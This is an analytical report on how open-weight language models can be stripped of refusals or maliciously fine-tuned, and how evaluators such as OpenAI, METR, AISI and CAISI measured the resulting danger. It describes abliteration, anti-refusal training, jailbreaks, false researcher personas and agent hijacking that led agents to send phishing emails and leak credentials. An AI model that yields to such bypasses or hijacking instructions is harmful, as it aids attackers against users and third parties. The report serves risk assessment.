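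The group's pilot study, published in July 2026, made some attempt to measure usefulness. It covered 27 models and nearly 2,500 responses, and testers asked each question only once, without follow-ups or jailbreaks. They used an AI agent to run equivalent web searches for what a competent person could have found in a comparable time, then graded how much each answer added. Fifteen of the models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond what was publicly available online. Nine gave technically accurate instructions that someone could act on.

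Two of the 27 models were modified copies of open models, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT*, the press release for the pilot, emphasised this near-total compliance. But the usefulness figures cover all 27 models, most of which still had their refusal training, so they don't isolate the effect of removing it. The testers also didn't observe anyone trying to use the answers. Accurate instructions are some evidence of decisive help, but many attackers fail for reasons that better instructions wouldn't fix.

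The October results also suggest that s can be much lower than a developer's tests imply, even when nobody has changed the weights. Users who declared themselves terrorists got a usable response just under 2% of the time, while users who said they were safety researchers got one 16.9% of the time. If those rates stood in for the chance that refusals fail, then with C at the invented value of 0.6, the residual risk of a hosted model would be about 0.01 for a terrorist who admitted it and 0.10 for one who lied and claimed to be a safety researcher, as a real attacker could. This difference is large for a hosted model but hardly affects the total once q is high.

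### How much capability survives

The remaining premise is that a model keeps most of its capabilities after its refusals are removed. This matters because a model that agrees to everything but can no longer reason is of no use to an attacker.

*Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) includes a direct test of whether removing refusals damages a model. The study is about whether models can tell when someone else has written the beginning of their answer, and its experiments involved removing refusals from several models. Before and after the removal, the researchers gave six of these models, with between 8 and 32 billion parameters, 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

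Four of the six models scored slightly higher without their refusals. The largest drop was Qwen3-32B's, from 74.7% to 72.6%. With 1,000 questions, a change of about one point could easily be chance, but this drop may be real, because a random change of the same kind left the model at 74.8%. Even so, an attacker would hardly notice a two-point loss.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, most with 8 billion parameters or fewer. The study attacked each model in nine ways and scored how fully, specifically and convincingly it then answered harmful requests, from 0 to 1. The main results include only attacks that lowered a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by no more than a tenth. Every model, including five that researchers had specially trained to resist tampering, scored above 0.74 on harmful requests after at least one of these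 attacks.

Some of those models refused few requests even before tampering; Mistral-7B-Instruct, for example, already scored 0.64. Hossain and colleagues also tried 40 variations of each attack on each model and reported the most harmful one that stayed within the limit. Their results therefore show what a patient attacker with some expertise could achieve, and a single careless attempt might be less effective.

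Without the limit on lost capability, the version of Qwen3-8B that looked most harmful under one of the attacks scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%. It would answer almost anything, but probably not well enough to help with something difficult. This is the best evidence for the objection that removing refusal training can ruin a model.

The formula can account for this damage if d is the share of C that survives removal. The residual risk is then qdC + (1 − q)(1 − s)C. With C at 0.6, s at 0.95 and q at 0.9, losing 10% of C (d = 0.9) lowers the risk from 0.543 to 0.489, and losing 70% (d = 0.3) lowers it to 0.165. These values are invented too, and a fall in an exam score wouldn't translate directly into d, but severe damage to the model would clearly lower the risk a lot.

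But the attacker largely chooses d. Someone who damaged Qwen3-8B that badly could try again, and Hossain and colleagues found a way to bring the same model to 0.89 on their harmfulness scale while staying within the limit of a tenth. The attacker could also use the original for harmless parts of the work and the modified copy only where the original refused. A developer could count on the damage only if every practical way of removing the refusals caused it, which some of the protections examined in a later section aim to achieve.

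Exam scores are an imperfect guide to what an attacker needs. Hossain and colleagues found that when a model lost at least a tenth of its MMLU-Pro score, it usually lost as much on tests of coding, mathematics, conversation and following instructions, so the exam does detect general damage. But it might miss a more specific fault that would matter a great deal in a cyberattack, such as losing track of a plan over many steps.

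*The Safety Gap Toolkit* offers more direct evidence about dangerous abilities. It reports tests of biochemical and cyber knowledge in Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters, with and without their safeguards. Models provided substantially more on these subjects when the testers removed their safeguards, and the increase was greater for larger models. That makes sense if larger models know more and their refusals had been withholding more. The formula's correction for refusals therefore matters most for larger models, which are also the ones for which developers would most like to rely on it.

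The evidence is most limited for the largest recent models. Hossain and colleagues ran early tests on models of 32 and 70 billion parameters and found them about as easy to tamper with as the small ones, but neither size is near the frontier. Hadley says that removing refusals at frontier scale is uncertain and often degrades performance, and he cites work by Aleksander Fafuła on unintended changes in how modified models make decisions. His admission carries some weight because he is campaigning for tests of this danger. An evaluator could reasonably allow for some performance loss in a very large model, but would need to measure it before relying on it.

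### How many people will use a modified copy

The argument so far concerns a determined group, and most users are not that determined. Bengio and colleagues expect that many will lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards from an open model, and limit their concern to highly motivated malicious actors. If they are right, refusals could still prevent a good deal of harm.

Suppose that 100 people want a model's help with something violent. Five are determined and have a 90% chance of using a modified copy, while the other 95 are casual and have a 2% chance. C stays at 0.6 and s at 0.95 for everyone, although casual people are surely less able to use what they learn. On these invented numbers, about 7 of the 100 would get decisive help, compared with 60 if the model had no refusals at all. The refusals would do a lot of good, almost all of it among the casual users.

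The usual reply is that only one person has to remove the refusals, because everyone else can use the result. If modified copies were so easy to find that the casual users had a 50% chance of using one, about 33 of the 100 would get decisive help. Getting past the refusals would then require only the ability to download a file. It would therefore be a mistake to equate casual users with the novices in OpenAI's High threshold for biology, since someone can know no biology and still be determined enough to look for a modified model.

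Plenty of copies are available. In May 2026, WXXI News reported that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024. Tech Against Terrorism counted more than 29,000 repositories on the site in late September that advertised models as uncensored or without safeguards. That total can't be compared with the May figure, because it covers every kind of model advertised that way and not only abliterated ones. It also counts listings, many of which could be repackaged versions of the same model, and the advertisements may not be true. But the 600 and 6,000 figures both count abliterated models, so they do show growth, and a few good copies would be enough for the reply to work.

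Most people who download these copies presumably aren't planning violence. Yacine Jernite, who leads Hugging Face's work on machine learning and society, told CBS News that "abliterated" shouldn't be taken to mean "harmful". He said his company used open models to investigate the attack on its servers after closed models refused to help. Schwartz mentioned cybersecurity research and catching criminals as legitimate uses. The number of copies is therefore evidence that an attacker could easily get one, but it is a poor measure of how many attackers there are.

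Some people may also weaken a model's refusals accidentally. Hossain and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning on harmless material made models more likely to answer harmful requests, with little loss of capability. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 on their harmfulness scale after such training, compared with 0.85 after deliberate attacks. A company that adapted an open model for customer service could therefore expose its customers to a less safe version, even if they would never have modified a model themselves.

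There is little direct evidence that attackers use modified copies. Tech Against Terrorism found no sign that terrorists or extremist groups had used the models it tested, apart from one extremist chatbot. WXXI News reported a few anecdotes, including someone in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives. Because people run these models privately, the lack of known cases is weaker evidence than it would be for a hosted service, but it is still some reason to doubt that q is already close to 1 for every kind of attacker. Some attackers may find ordinary chatbots helpful enough. Hadley's group has recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI served as an operational assistant, but he doesn't attribute them to modified models.

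The extremist chatbot shows how one modified copy can serve many people. According to LBC, a self-described National Socialist took a model with its refusals removed, gave it a persona and sold access for $14.88, a number significant to neo-Nazis. It answered questions about making explosives and biological toxins. Customers needed no technical skill, and the model presented itself as sympathetic to their cause. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a US counterterrorism centre who has studied abliterated models, worries more about this encouragement than about the information, especially for someone with no other social contact. A risk formula based on decisive help does not count the harm from such encouragement.

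Hadley fears a larger version of the same thing, in which someone hosts a modified frontier model in a country that tolerates it and sells access to anyone. Customers would no longer need expensive hardware, but they would again depend on a host, though an uncooperative one. The service would need a great deal of computing power, it might keep records of its customers, and the police or its suppliers could shut it down. Hadley wants companies that rent out computing power to check customers who run modified models at scale. So if only a data centre can run a model, the claim that one copy can serve everyone depends on whether such a service could stay in business. The claim doesn't depend on this for a model that runs on a laptop, because each user can keep a private copy.

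Tech Against Terrorism also wants hosting sites to hide modified models that fail an independent test from search results, and to verify the identity of anyone who wants access to them. Jernite objects that some of the organization's recommendations are incompatible with open research. If sites adopted these measures, casual users would probably find fewer modified copies, and the original model's refusals would protect against more of these users. A group planning a chemical weapon could still make its own modified copy for a few hundred dollars or less.

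## Testing a model as an attacker would modify it

Someone with serious plans to misuse an open-weight model may never run the version its developer uploads. Tse and colleagues therefore consider capability tests after adversarial fine-tuning necessary before an open release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also treats these tests as necessary for judging the worst case, but says it is still unclear how to estimate that worst case rigorously.

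### Four versions of one model

Evaluators can test a model as shipped, which for a hosted model includes the host's classifiers and monitoring. They can also switch off these system-level safeguards but leave the weights unchanged, in which case the model may still refuse. They can remove the refusals without teaching the model anything new, or maliciously fine-tune it to be as good as possible at something dangerous.

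| Version tested | Who might use a model like this | What a score below the threshold leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| As shipped | People who take the model as they find it | What the model could do if its safeguards failed |
| System-level safeguards off | Someone who has got past a host's classifiers, or anyone who downloads an open model | Whether refusals held the score down |
| Refusals removed | Someone who makes or downloads a modified copy | Whether further training would add dangerous skill |
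| Maliciously fine-tuned | A team with money, expertise and suitable data | Whether a richer or more inventive team would get further |

If a model scores above a capability threshold in any of these conditions, it has that capability. A score below the threshold is evidence only about what people could do with the model in that condition or a weaker one. The first two conditions are almost the same for an open-weight model, since published weights come without a host's safeguards.

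Tse and colleagues divide the people who might misuse an open model into four groups. Ordinary users don't change the weights, though they may use published jailbreaks. Skilled developers can modify a model on a single machine, and professional teams can retrain it fully and build software around it. The best-resourced actors have expertise, data and computing power comparable to a model developer's. Testing the model as shipped isn't enough to assess the risk even from ordinary users, since they can download copies that the other groups have modified.

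Tse and colleagues say that tampering with a model gives a tighter upper bound on what attackers could get from it than ordinary testing does. This is true only if the testers are at least as good at tampering as the attackers. Otherwise, tampering gives another lower bound, though probably a higher one than ordinary testing gives.

Developers could also compensate for a weaker test with a stricter limit. Tse and colleagues recommend that an open model count as crossing a threshold at a lower as-released score than a proprietary one. This would help a small developer that can't afford a large fine-tuning experiment. To decide how much lower the limit should be, though, someone would probably still have to fine-tune at least a few models and measure how much their scores rise.

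### How refusals can hide capability

Suppose a framework sets a limit of 35% on a test of 100 hacking tasks, and a model could solve 40 of them. The model refuses a quarter of the tasks at random, including about 10 of the 40 it could have solved. It scores 30% and passes, although it would have failed if it had attempted everything. (These numbers are invented.)

If a model could solve a share p of the tasks but refuses a share r at random, its expected score is p(1 − r). An evaluator who knows r can estimate p. For example, if the model refuses 25 of 100 tasks and scores 30%, dividing 30% by 0.75 gives 40%. But real refusals probably aren't random. A model is more likely to refuse the tasks that look most harmful, and these may be the ones that matter most for the threshold. A model that could solve 40 of the tasks would score 15% if all 25 refusals fell on those 40, and 40% if they all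 fell on tasks it would have failed anyway.

The evaluator doesn't know p and has to infer it from the results. If the model solves 30 tasks, fails 45 and refuses 25, it could be able to solve anywhere from 30 to 55 of them. The limit of 35 is within that range, so the evaluator can't tell whether the model exceeds it without getting it to attempt the refused tasks.

Repeating a request is sometimes enough to get past a refusal. AISI dealt with DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by giving it the same tasks a few more times. This works only if the model refuses inconsistently.

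OpenAI found a much more extreme case in its own open model, gpt-oss-120b. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports the model's results on long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, on which human experts scored about 20%. The released version scored zero because it refused to answer. A version that OpenAI trained to comply and to get better at biology scored higher than the experts. The score of zero accurately described the released model's behaviour but greatly understated what the weights could do.

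### How the gap changes with model size

*The Safety Gap Toolkit*, from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, compares models before and after their safeguards are removed. The researchers wanted to measure a model's ability to give accurate, usable answers to harmful requests, which they call its effective dangerous capability. A direct test would need a set of realistic harmful requests with expert answers. They knew of no such set, and publishing one would be dangerous.

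They therefore multiplied two simpler measurements:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance.

Accuracy is the share of questions a model gets right on a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons and hacking. Most of the questions are harmless in themselves, and the researchers scored them in a way that yields an answer even when the model would otherwise refuse. Compliance is the share of openly harmful requests that the model agrees to answer. To measure it, the researchers wrote 1,111 requests about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks with the help of another language model. The safety gap is the difference between a model's effective dangerous capability with and without its safeguards.

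The tests covered five of Meta's Llama-3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest. Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy, but it raised compliance with harmful biology requests from typically less than 5% to as much as 95%.

Suppose every model complies with 4% of requests before modification and 95% after it. The smallest model would go from 0.02 to 0.52, and the largest from 0.03 to 0.81. The gap would be about 0.50 for the smallest model and 0.77 for the largest, entirely because the larger model knows more. The researchers found this pattern in their real measurements of both Llama-3 and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 models.

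With safeguards in place, nearly all the Llama models scored below 0.05, and scores were roughly constant across model sizes. The exception was a 70-billion-parameter model that complied more often. Larger models contained more knowledge but were also better at refusing. Someone who tested only the released versions could easily have concluded that a model with 405 billion parameters was about as dangerous as one with 1 billion.

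The measure probably understates this growth, because guessing alone would get about a quarter of the multiple-choice questions right. After a standard correction for guessing, the smallest model's accuracy would be about 40% and the largest's about 80%. With the compliance rates assumed above, the largest model's gap would then be twice the smallest's, instead of about one and a half times.

The scores may also be too high. A model may know the answers to harmless biology questions but be worse at answering dangerous ones, even when it agrees to try. Modified models can also give poorer answers in general. When the researchers tested this with harmless trivia questions, quality fell by 10 to 30 percentage points or hardly at all, depending on how they had removed the safeguards. The multiple-choice test didn't detect this loss. But the loss was smaller in larger models, so it doesn't explain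 the widening gap.

Both model families had fairly ordinary safety training, so the results might not apply to a model whose developer designed its safeguards to resist tampering. The results are still more informative about danger than refusal scores alone, which measure only a model's willingness to answer.

The FAR.AI researchers found no sign in developers' disclosures that Meta or Alibaba had tested these models without safeguards. DeepSeek had reported no safety evaluations of its R1 model. Tse and colleagues now recommend estimating the safety gap before training begins, when a developer can still choose a smaller model or spend more on safety training.

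### OpenAI's attack on gpt-oss

The FAR.AI researchers removed safeguards but didn't try to make the models better at anything dangerous. OpenAI did both to gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the default model was below OpenAI's indicative thresholds for High in all three areas the company tracks. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI then tested whether an attacker could get it to High in biology or cybersecurity.

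OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data, and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker couldn't have built a comparable model from scratch but could do a lot of additional training. To simulate this attacker, OpenAI used its most effective in-house training methods, which were presumably better than those available to most attackers.

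Wallace and colleagues studied two kinds of malicious fine-tuning. The first, anti-refusal training, was meant only to stop the model refusing. It reduced refusals of unsafe requests to close to zero while preserving performance on tests such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The second trained the model in a particular dangerous skill. For biology, OpenAI gave the model specialised material and trained it to use a web browser better. For cybersecurity, OpenAI trained it to solve hacking challenges with a command-line terminal and a browser.

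OpenAI didn't fine-tune the model for AI self-improvement because the model was far below High in that area and OpenAI thought a little more training was unlikely to help much. It did test a version without refusals in that area, and that version also fell clearly short of High.

#### Biology

OpenAI ran four biology tests of its own, and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, helped run four more. The main comparison was with a version of o3 that didn't refuse. OpenAI had judged o3, a closed model, to be below High. The open-weight comparisons were with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

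| Test | What it measures | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against other open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Practical know-how that is hard to find in writing | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding mistakes in laboratory protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about creating a biological threat | Lower | Within noise of all three |
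| TroubleshootingBench | Working out why an experiment failed, using unpublished protocols | Lower | Higher than its competitors, by more than chance |
| SecureBio's four tests, on average | Knowledge of pathogens, virology and molecular biology | About the same | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing |

Fine-tuning made a large difference on several of these tests, partly because the model stopped refusing and partly because it got better at biology. The model still couldn't match experts at debugging protocols, even though OpenAI had added training material specifically for that. Taking the most common answer from several copies of the model didn't help either.

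The comparison with o3 is reassuring only to the extent that o3 was well below the High threshold, and it may not have been. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, pointed out that o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. OpenAI was also already treating ChatGPT Agent, another of its closed products, as High in biology. A model slightly weaker than o3 could therefore still have been fairly close to the threshold.

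OpenAI compared a maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss with other open models in roughly their ordinary state. The same training would probably have improved those models too, and gpt-oss would have stood out less. To compensate in part, OpenAI tested a Perplexity research product that was apparently a version of DeepSeek R1 adapted for browsing. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability but wouldn't significantly advance the frontier.

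#### Cybersecurity

Fine-tuning achieved much less in cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player finds a hidden piece of text by breaking into a program or system. They trained gpt-oss on 264 of the easier challenges and tested it on the professional-level ones. Its score on those rose too little to rule out chance, and every version of the model scored below o3. They also tried the models on five simulated networks, four of which they rated easy. No model got through any of them without hints.

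The effect was small partly because gpt-oss had never refused these cyber tasks, so anti-refusal training had no hidden ability to uncover. Browsing didn't help much either. The fine-tuned model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing moved it closer to a solution in only 4%. It failed mostly because it wasted time on slow commands, had trouble with its tools, and abandoned promising approaches too early, problems that have little to do with hacking. OpenAI wasn't surprised that a little more training made little difference, because it had already trained gpt-oss extensively on general work of this kind.

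The researchers tried several other ways to raise the score, but none added more than four percentage points. They estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching open-source code in private might be able to make that many attempts, but they would be a serious problem against a live system, where each failure could alert the defenders.

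#### What the study leaves uncertain

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b didn't reach High in either area, even after fine-tuning with the company's best methods. This helped OpenAI decide to publish the weights.

OpenAI's researchers acknowledge that they may not have brought out the full capabilities of gpt-oss. Their training sets were fairly small and included no real zero-day vulnerabilities. They used simple software around the model, although other researchers had got better hacking results by dividing the work among several AI agents. An attacker could also do further pretraining on the hazardous biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. On biology tests, gpt-oss did about as well as o4-mini, a similar closed model trained without the same reduction in biology data. This is some evidence that the extra pretraining would not bring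 an easy gain, but it also suggests that the filtering achieved little.

Most of the tests measure harmless skills that an attacker would need, and nobody in the study tried to carry out a harmful task from start to finish. Some of the cyber scores were also too noisy to distinguish between models. The study is still much stronger evidence about the release than a refusal rate would be, because the researchers tried hard to make the model fail and reported their methods.

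### METR's review of the method

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI asked METR and other outside reviewers to examine the fine-tuning experiments. METR checked whether the method was good enough to determine if an attacker could get the model to High. It didn't assess the model's capabilities as a whole or whether OpenAI should publish the weights.

METR received an early draft of the study, a detailed description of the training data, and transcripts from tests of o4-mini, on which OpenAI had first tried the method. OpenAI then ran the gpt-oss experiments in light of the reviewers' comments, so METR had no gpt-oss results to examine when it made its recommendations. OpenAI considered recommendations in scope only if they concerned catastrophic risk, would improve the tests, and could be carried out within 14 business days.

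METR made 17 recommendations and classed six as highly urgent. Several were about ProtocolQA, the one biology test on which o3 hadn't beaten the experts. For that reason, it seemed likely to determine whether a model counted as High. METR asked OpenAI to check that the test was reliable and to train gpt-oss on material that resembled it more closely. OpenAI found that an earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, corrected it, and retested all the models.

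METR made another urgent request, for refusal rates before and after fine-tuning, so that readers could tell whether a model failed a task because it refused or because it couldn't do it. OpenAI responded by publishing results for a version that had received only anti-refusal training. METR also asked for results with more computing power per question and a clearer description of the assumed attacker, and OpenAI provided both.

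The remaining urgent request was for clear criteria for rating a model High, and OpenAI only partly met it. It told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but didn't reveal what they were, how it had chosen them, or how the registration worked. An outsider can therefore check that gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests, but not how far either model was from High. This is a significant weakness because the study's main finding is that gpt-oss didn't reach High.

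OpenAI counted nine of the 17 recommendations as adopted, while METR's table lists eight as implemented. The difference may come from the recommendation that OpenAI partly adopted. OpenAI acted on five of the seven recommendations about drawing out the model's abilities, but only two of the six about additional tests. METR therefore probably had more influence on how hard OpenAI trained the model than on what OpenAI measured afterwards.

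The assumptions about the attacker also left out one of the more worrying possibilities for an open model, that an attacker could build on someone else's retraining. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that does major retraining for its own purposes and publishes the new weights. An attacker could then start with a much more capable model than OpenAI had tested, without paying for the retraining. METR's reviewers weren't asked to consider this.

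METR did the review under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval before publishing its account. METR says this didn't change its conclusions, but that OpenAI asked it to remove a comparison between the published study and an earlier draft. METR had made that comparison when discussing the missing criteria for High, so readers lost some information about the part of the study that was hardest for them to check.

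### Testing open models against closed ones

Government evaluators have since tested stronger open models, though less aggressively than OpenAI tested gpt-oss. In July 2026, AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro without fine-tuning them or looking for special ways to improve their performance. This is closest to testing the models as shipped. However, because the models rarely refused and had repeated attempts, their cyber scores are a reasonable guide to what they could do without refusal training.

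AISI found that the two models were about four to seven months behind the closed frontier, compared with six to ten months for open models released from January to September 2025. It thinks it slightly underestimated the open models' peak capabilities, so the real gap could be smaller. But AISI doesn't state in its post whether it tested the closed models without their system-level safeguards. If classifiers blocked some of their work, those models would have scored too low and the real gap could be larger.

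In the simulated network tests, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps of the 32-step attack and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or couldn't keep a long plan going. Different kinds of training might help with these two problems, so a fine-tuning experiment could have helped AISI judge how easily an attacker might get the model past that point.

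Cost also affects what an attacker can get from a model. AISI estimated that a full-length run on the network would cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro did worse on the network than the other models, but an attacker could afford many more attempts with it.

When UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), they ran the American closed models with system-level safeguards off, even though the public versions have them on. Kimi K3's own safeguards hadn't held it back, so this let the institutes compare the models' capabilities. With safeguards on, the American models might have scored lower, which would have made Kimi K3 look closer to the frontier than it was.

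On the same 32-step network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, six steps further than GLM-5.2. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models in earlier tests had completed it in six and seven out of ten. If the attempts were independent, one success in ten is compatible with a true success rate from less than 1% to about 45%. But one success is enough to show that the model can attack a small, weakly defended network on its own once it has initial access.

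The other test, ExploitBench, uses 41 real vulnerabilities in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript to measure how far a model gets from a known flaw towards a working exploit. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and 76.2% for the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The most capable American models achieved it on 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

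These results were preliminary. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests the institutes could run, and the institutes had to estimate Kimi K3's overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone. The weights are now public, so an attacker could train Kimi K3 on exploit development. The assessment doesn't establish whether the model would still score zero out of 41 after such training.

The institutes' comparison is the right way to judge how capable Kimi K3 is, but an attacker choosing between models would compare what they could use. A closed model that can write better exploits may be less useful to them if its host's classifiers block the work. A later section discusses how this affects marginal risk.

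### How far the 2025 result carries

OpenAI's finding that gpt-oss stayed below High is weak evidence about the ratings of later open models. Soon after its release, comparisons were still mixed. In CAISI's tests, the later Kimi K2 Thinking scored higher than gpt-oss on one cyber benchmark, CVE-Bench (50.5% to 42.2%), but lower on another, Cybench (40.0% to 49.5%). The difference was much clearer by July 2026, when Kimi K3 could sometimes complete a 32-step attack unaided, whereas gpt-oss had got through none of OpenAI's mostly easy networks without hints. The networks differed, so the comparison is rough, but it would be hard to argue that gpt-oss's rating applies to Kimi K3.

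The finding that cyber fine-tuning adds little might carry over better to newer models. Their developers have good commercial reasons to train them extensively on coding and tool use, so an attacker may find few easy improvements left. But gpt-oss was limited mainly by general problems such as poor time management. A model that has overcome those problems might instead be limited by a lack of specialised hacking knowledge, which malicious fine-tuning could supply. Only a test of the newer model would show which effect is larger.

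It will also be harder to use another model as a reference point. OpenAI could take some reassurance from gpt-oss scoring below o3 because it had already rated o3 below High. If evaluators find that a new open model is slightly weaker than a closed model that has reached High, they still won't know whether the open model has reached it too. They would need the explicit criteria that METR asked for and OpenAI hasn't published.

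The result may become less reliable even for gpt-oss. Its weights haven't changed since August 2025, but attackers can now use better software around the model, better training methods and data from newer models. OpenAI could repeat the experiment with these improvements, but it couldn't withdraw the model if the result changed. Tse and colleagues recommend new tests whenever a developer materially changes a model's training, architecture, tools or form of release. That rule covers new models well, but it wouldn't require a new test when only the attackers have improved.

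Wallace and colleagues didn't expect their result to last for open models in general. They wrote that even small open models might reach High if capabilities kept growing at a similar pace, and that continuing to release models safely would probably require new kinds of protection.

Moonshot has tried one such protection with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model it announced in October 2026. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reported that the company had removed cyber-related material from the model's training. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained without these precautions. Nobody outside the company has verified the scores. Even if they are accurate, they don't show how much of the 9.5-point gap an attacker could close with further training, because Moonshot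 trained both versions itself.

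## What jailbreak and agent-hijacking scores show

It takes time, skill and money to retrain a model the way an attacker would, and government evaluators have mostly tested open-weight models with the weights unchanged. Their reports often include scores for resistance to jailbreaks and to agent hijacking. A developer that hosts its model can count both scores in the model's favour. For a model that anyone can download and retrain, a good jailbreak score is weak evidence about serious misuse, but a good hijacking score still reflects a protection that most users will want to keep.

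### Who controls the weights

Someone who has downloaded a model and wants to use it in a cyberattack can remove its refusals instead of looking for a jailbreak, while a company that runs the same model as an agent wants to keep the model's resistance to hijacking.

Let J be the share of harmful requests that a model answers under the best available jailbreak, and W the share it answers once someone has removed its refusals. A person with the weights can use whichever method works better, so the share of requests they can get answered is

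max(J, W).

Suppose W is 89%, the lower of the two rates that Tech Against Terrorism found for modified models in its pilot study. If better refusal training cut J from 94% to 8%, people using a hosted version would get answers to far fewer of their harmful requests, but someone with the weights would still get answers to 89% of theirs. So an open model with a high J is easy to misuse, and one with a low J may be too. In the residual-risk formula, a jailbreak score helps to estimate s but doesn't change q.

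A hijacker, however, has to attack whatever weights the victim is running, though they can rewrite the hidden instructions as often as they like. If a developer halves the success rate of these attacks against the published model, everyone who deploys that model unchanged benefits.

### The DeepSeek evaluation

CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek tested both jailbreaking and agent hijacking. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, according to *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, an announcement by NIST, CAISI's parent agency. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reported that CAISI ran weights on its own machines instead of using developers' services. That can only apply to the DeepSeek models and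 gpt-oss, since the other three are closed. The DeepSeek results therefore apply to the weights alone, without any filter that DeepSeek might add in its own service.

R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models. TechRepublic gives ranges of 95% to 100% for DeepSeek and 5% to 12% for the American models on requests for things like phishing messages and malware.

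For GPT-5 and Opus 4, a rate of about 8% reflects an obstacle that malicious customers face. It means much less for gpt-oss, which was also in the American group. NIST doesn't give a separate figure for gpt-oss, but it presumably did far better than the DeepSeek models. Yet OpenAI had already almost eliminated the model's refusals through its own fine-tuning. For anyone willing to do the same, or to look for a modified copy, refusals would be little reason to choose R1-0528 over gpt-oss.

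In the hijacking tests, agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than those on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and passed on users' login credentials. A business can't judge its risk from the ratio alone, because 12 times 1% is 12% and 12 times 5% is 60%. But the difference would matter to any business choosing a model to read its email, and just as much if the business ran the model on its own servers.

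The jailbreak ratio, 94 to 8, is also about 12 to 1. It deserves very little weight in a comparison of how dangerous these open models are in an attacker's hands, but the hijacking ratio deserves serious attention when comparing how safe they are to deploy.

NIST presented the evaluation as a contest between American and "adversary" AI, and the US Commerce Secretary used it to warn against relying on foreign models. This political framing is a reason to examine the evaluation's design and not just the headlines. CAISI still seems willing to credit a Chinese developer, as its next report shows.

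### What GLM-5.2 refused

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), completed in July, covers the same open-weight model that AISI tested for hacking ability. CAISI gave the model 30 requests for help with offensive hacking, such as thinking up an attack, writing an exploit, sabotaging a system or evading common defences. Each request stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, because defenders have good reasons to ask for many of the same things and helping with a neutrally worded request wouldn't necessarily be wrong.

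CAISI first made each request without a jailbreak, then tried 30 publicly available jailbreaks and reported the most effective one for each model. It used other models to judge whether each answer fully complied. An answer can comply and still be useless, so CAISI also measured how many of the keywords relevant to the request appeared in it.

GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests, even with the best jailbreak. The jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed, so someone who got past a refusal this way might not have learned much. GLM-5.2 did much better than R1-0528, although CAISI used different tests for the two models.

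The result has limits even for a hosted model. The test used 30 requests, so one changed answer would move the score by more than three percentage points. Each request was a single message, and an attacker might do better by persisting over a long conversation. The jailbreaks were public, so Z.ai could have trained the model against them, and nobody had designed them specifically for GLM-5.2.

CAISI then gave the model ten tasks from ExploitBench, the Chrome exploit-development test that it later used on Kimi K3. CAISI counted how many messages a model completed, up to 300, before the model or its safeguards stopped the work. GLM-5.2 never refused. Ten tasks is a small sample, but a model that refused a quarter of such tasks at random would have only about a 6% chance of refusing none of the ten.

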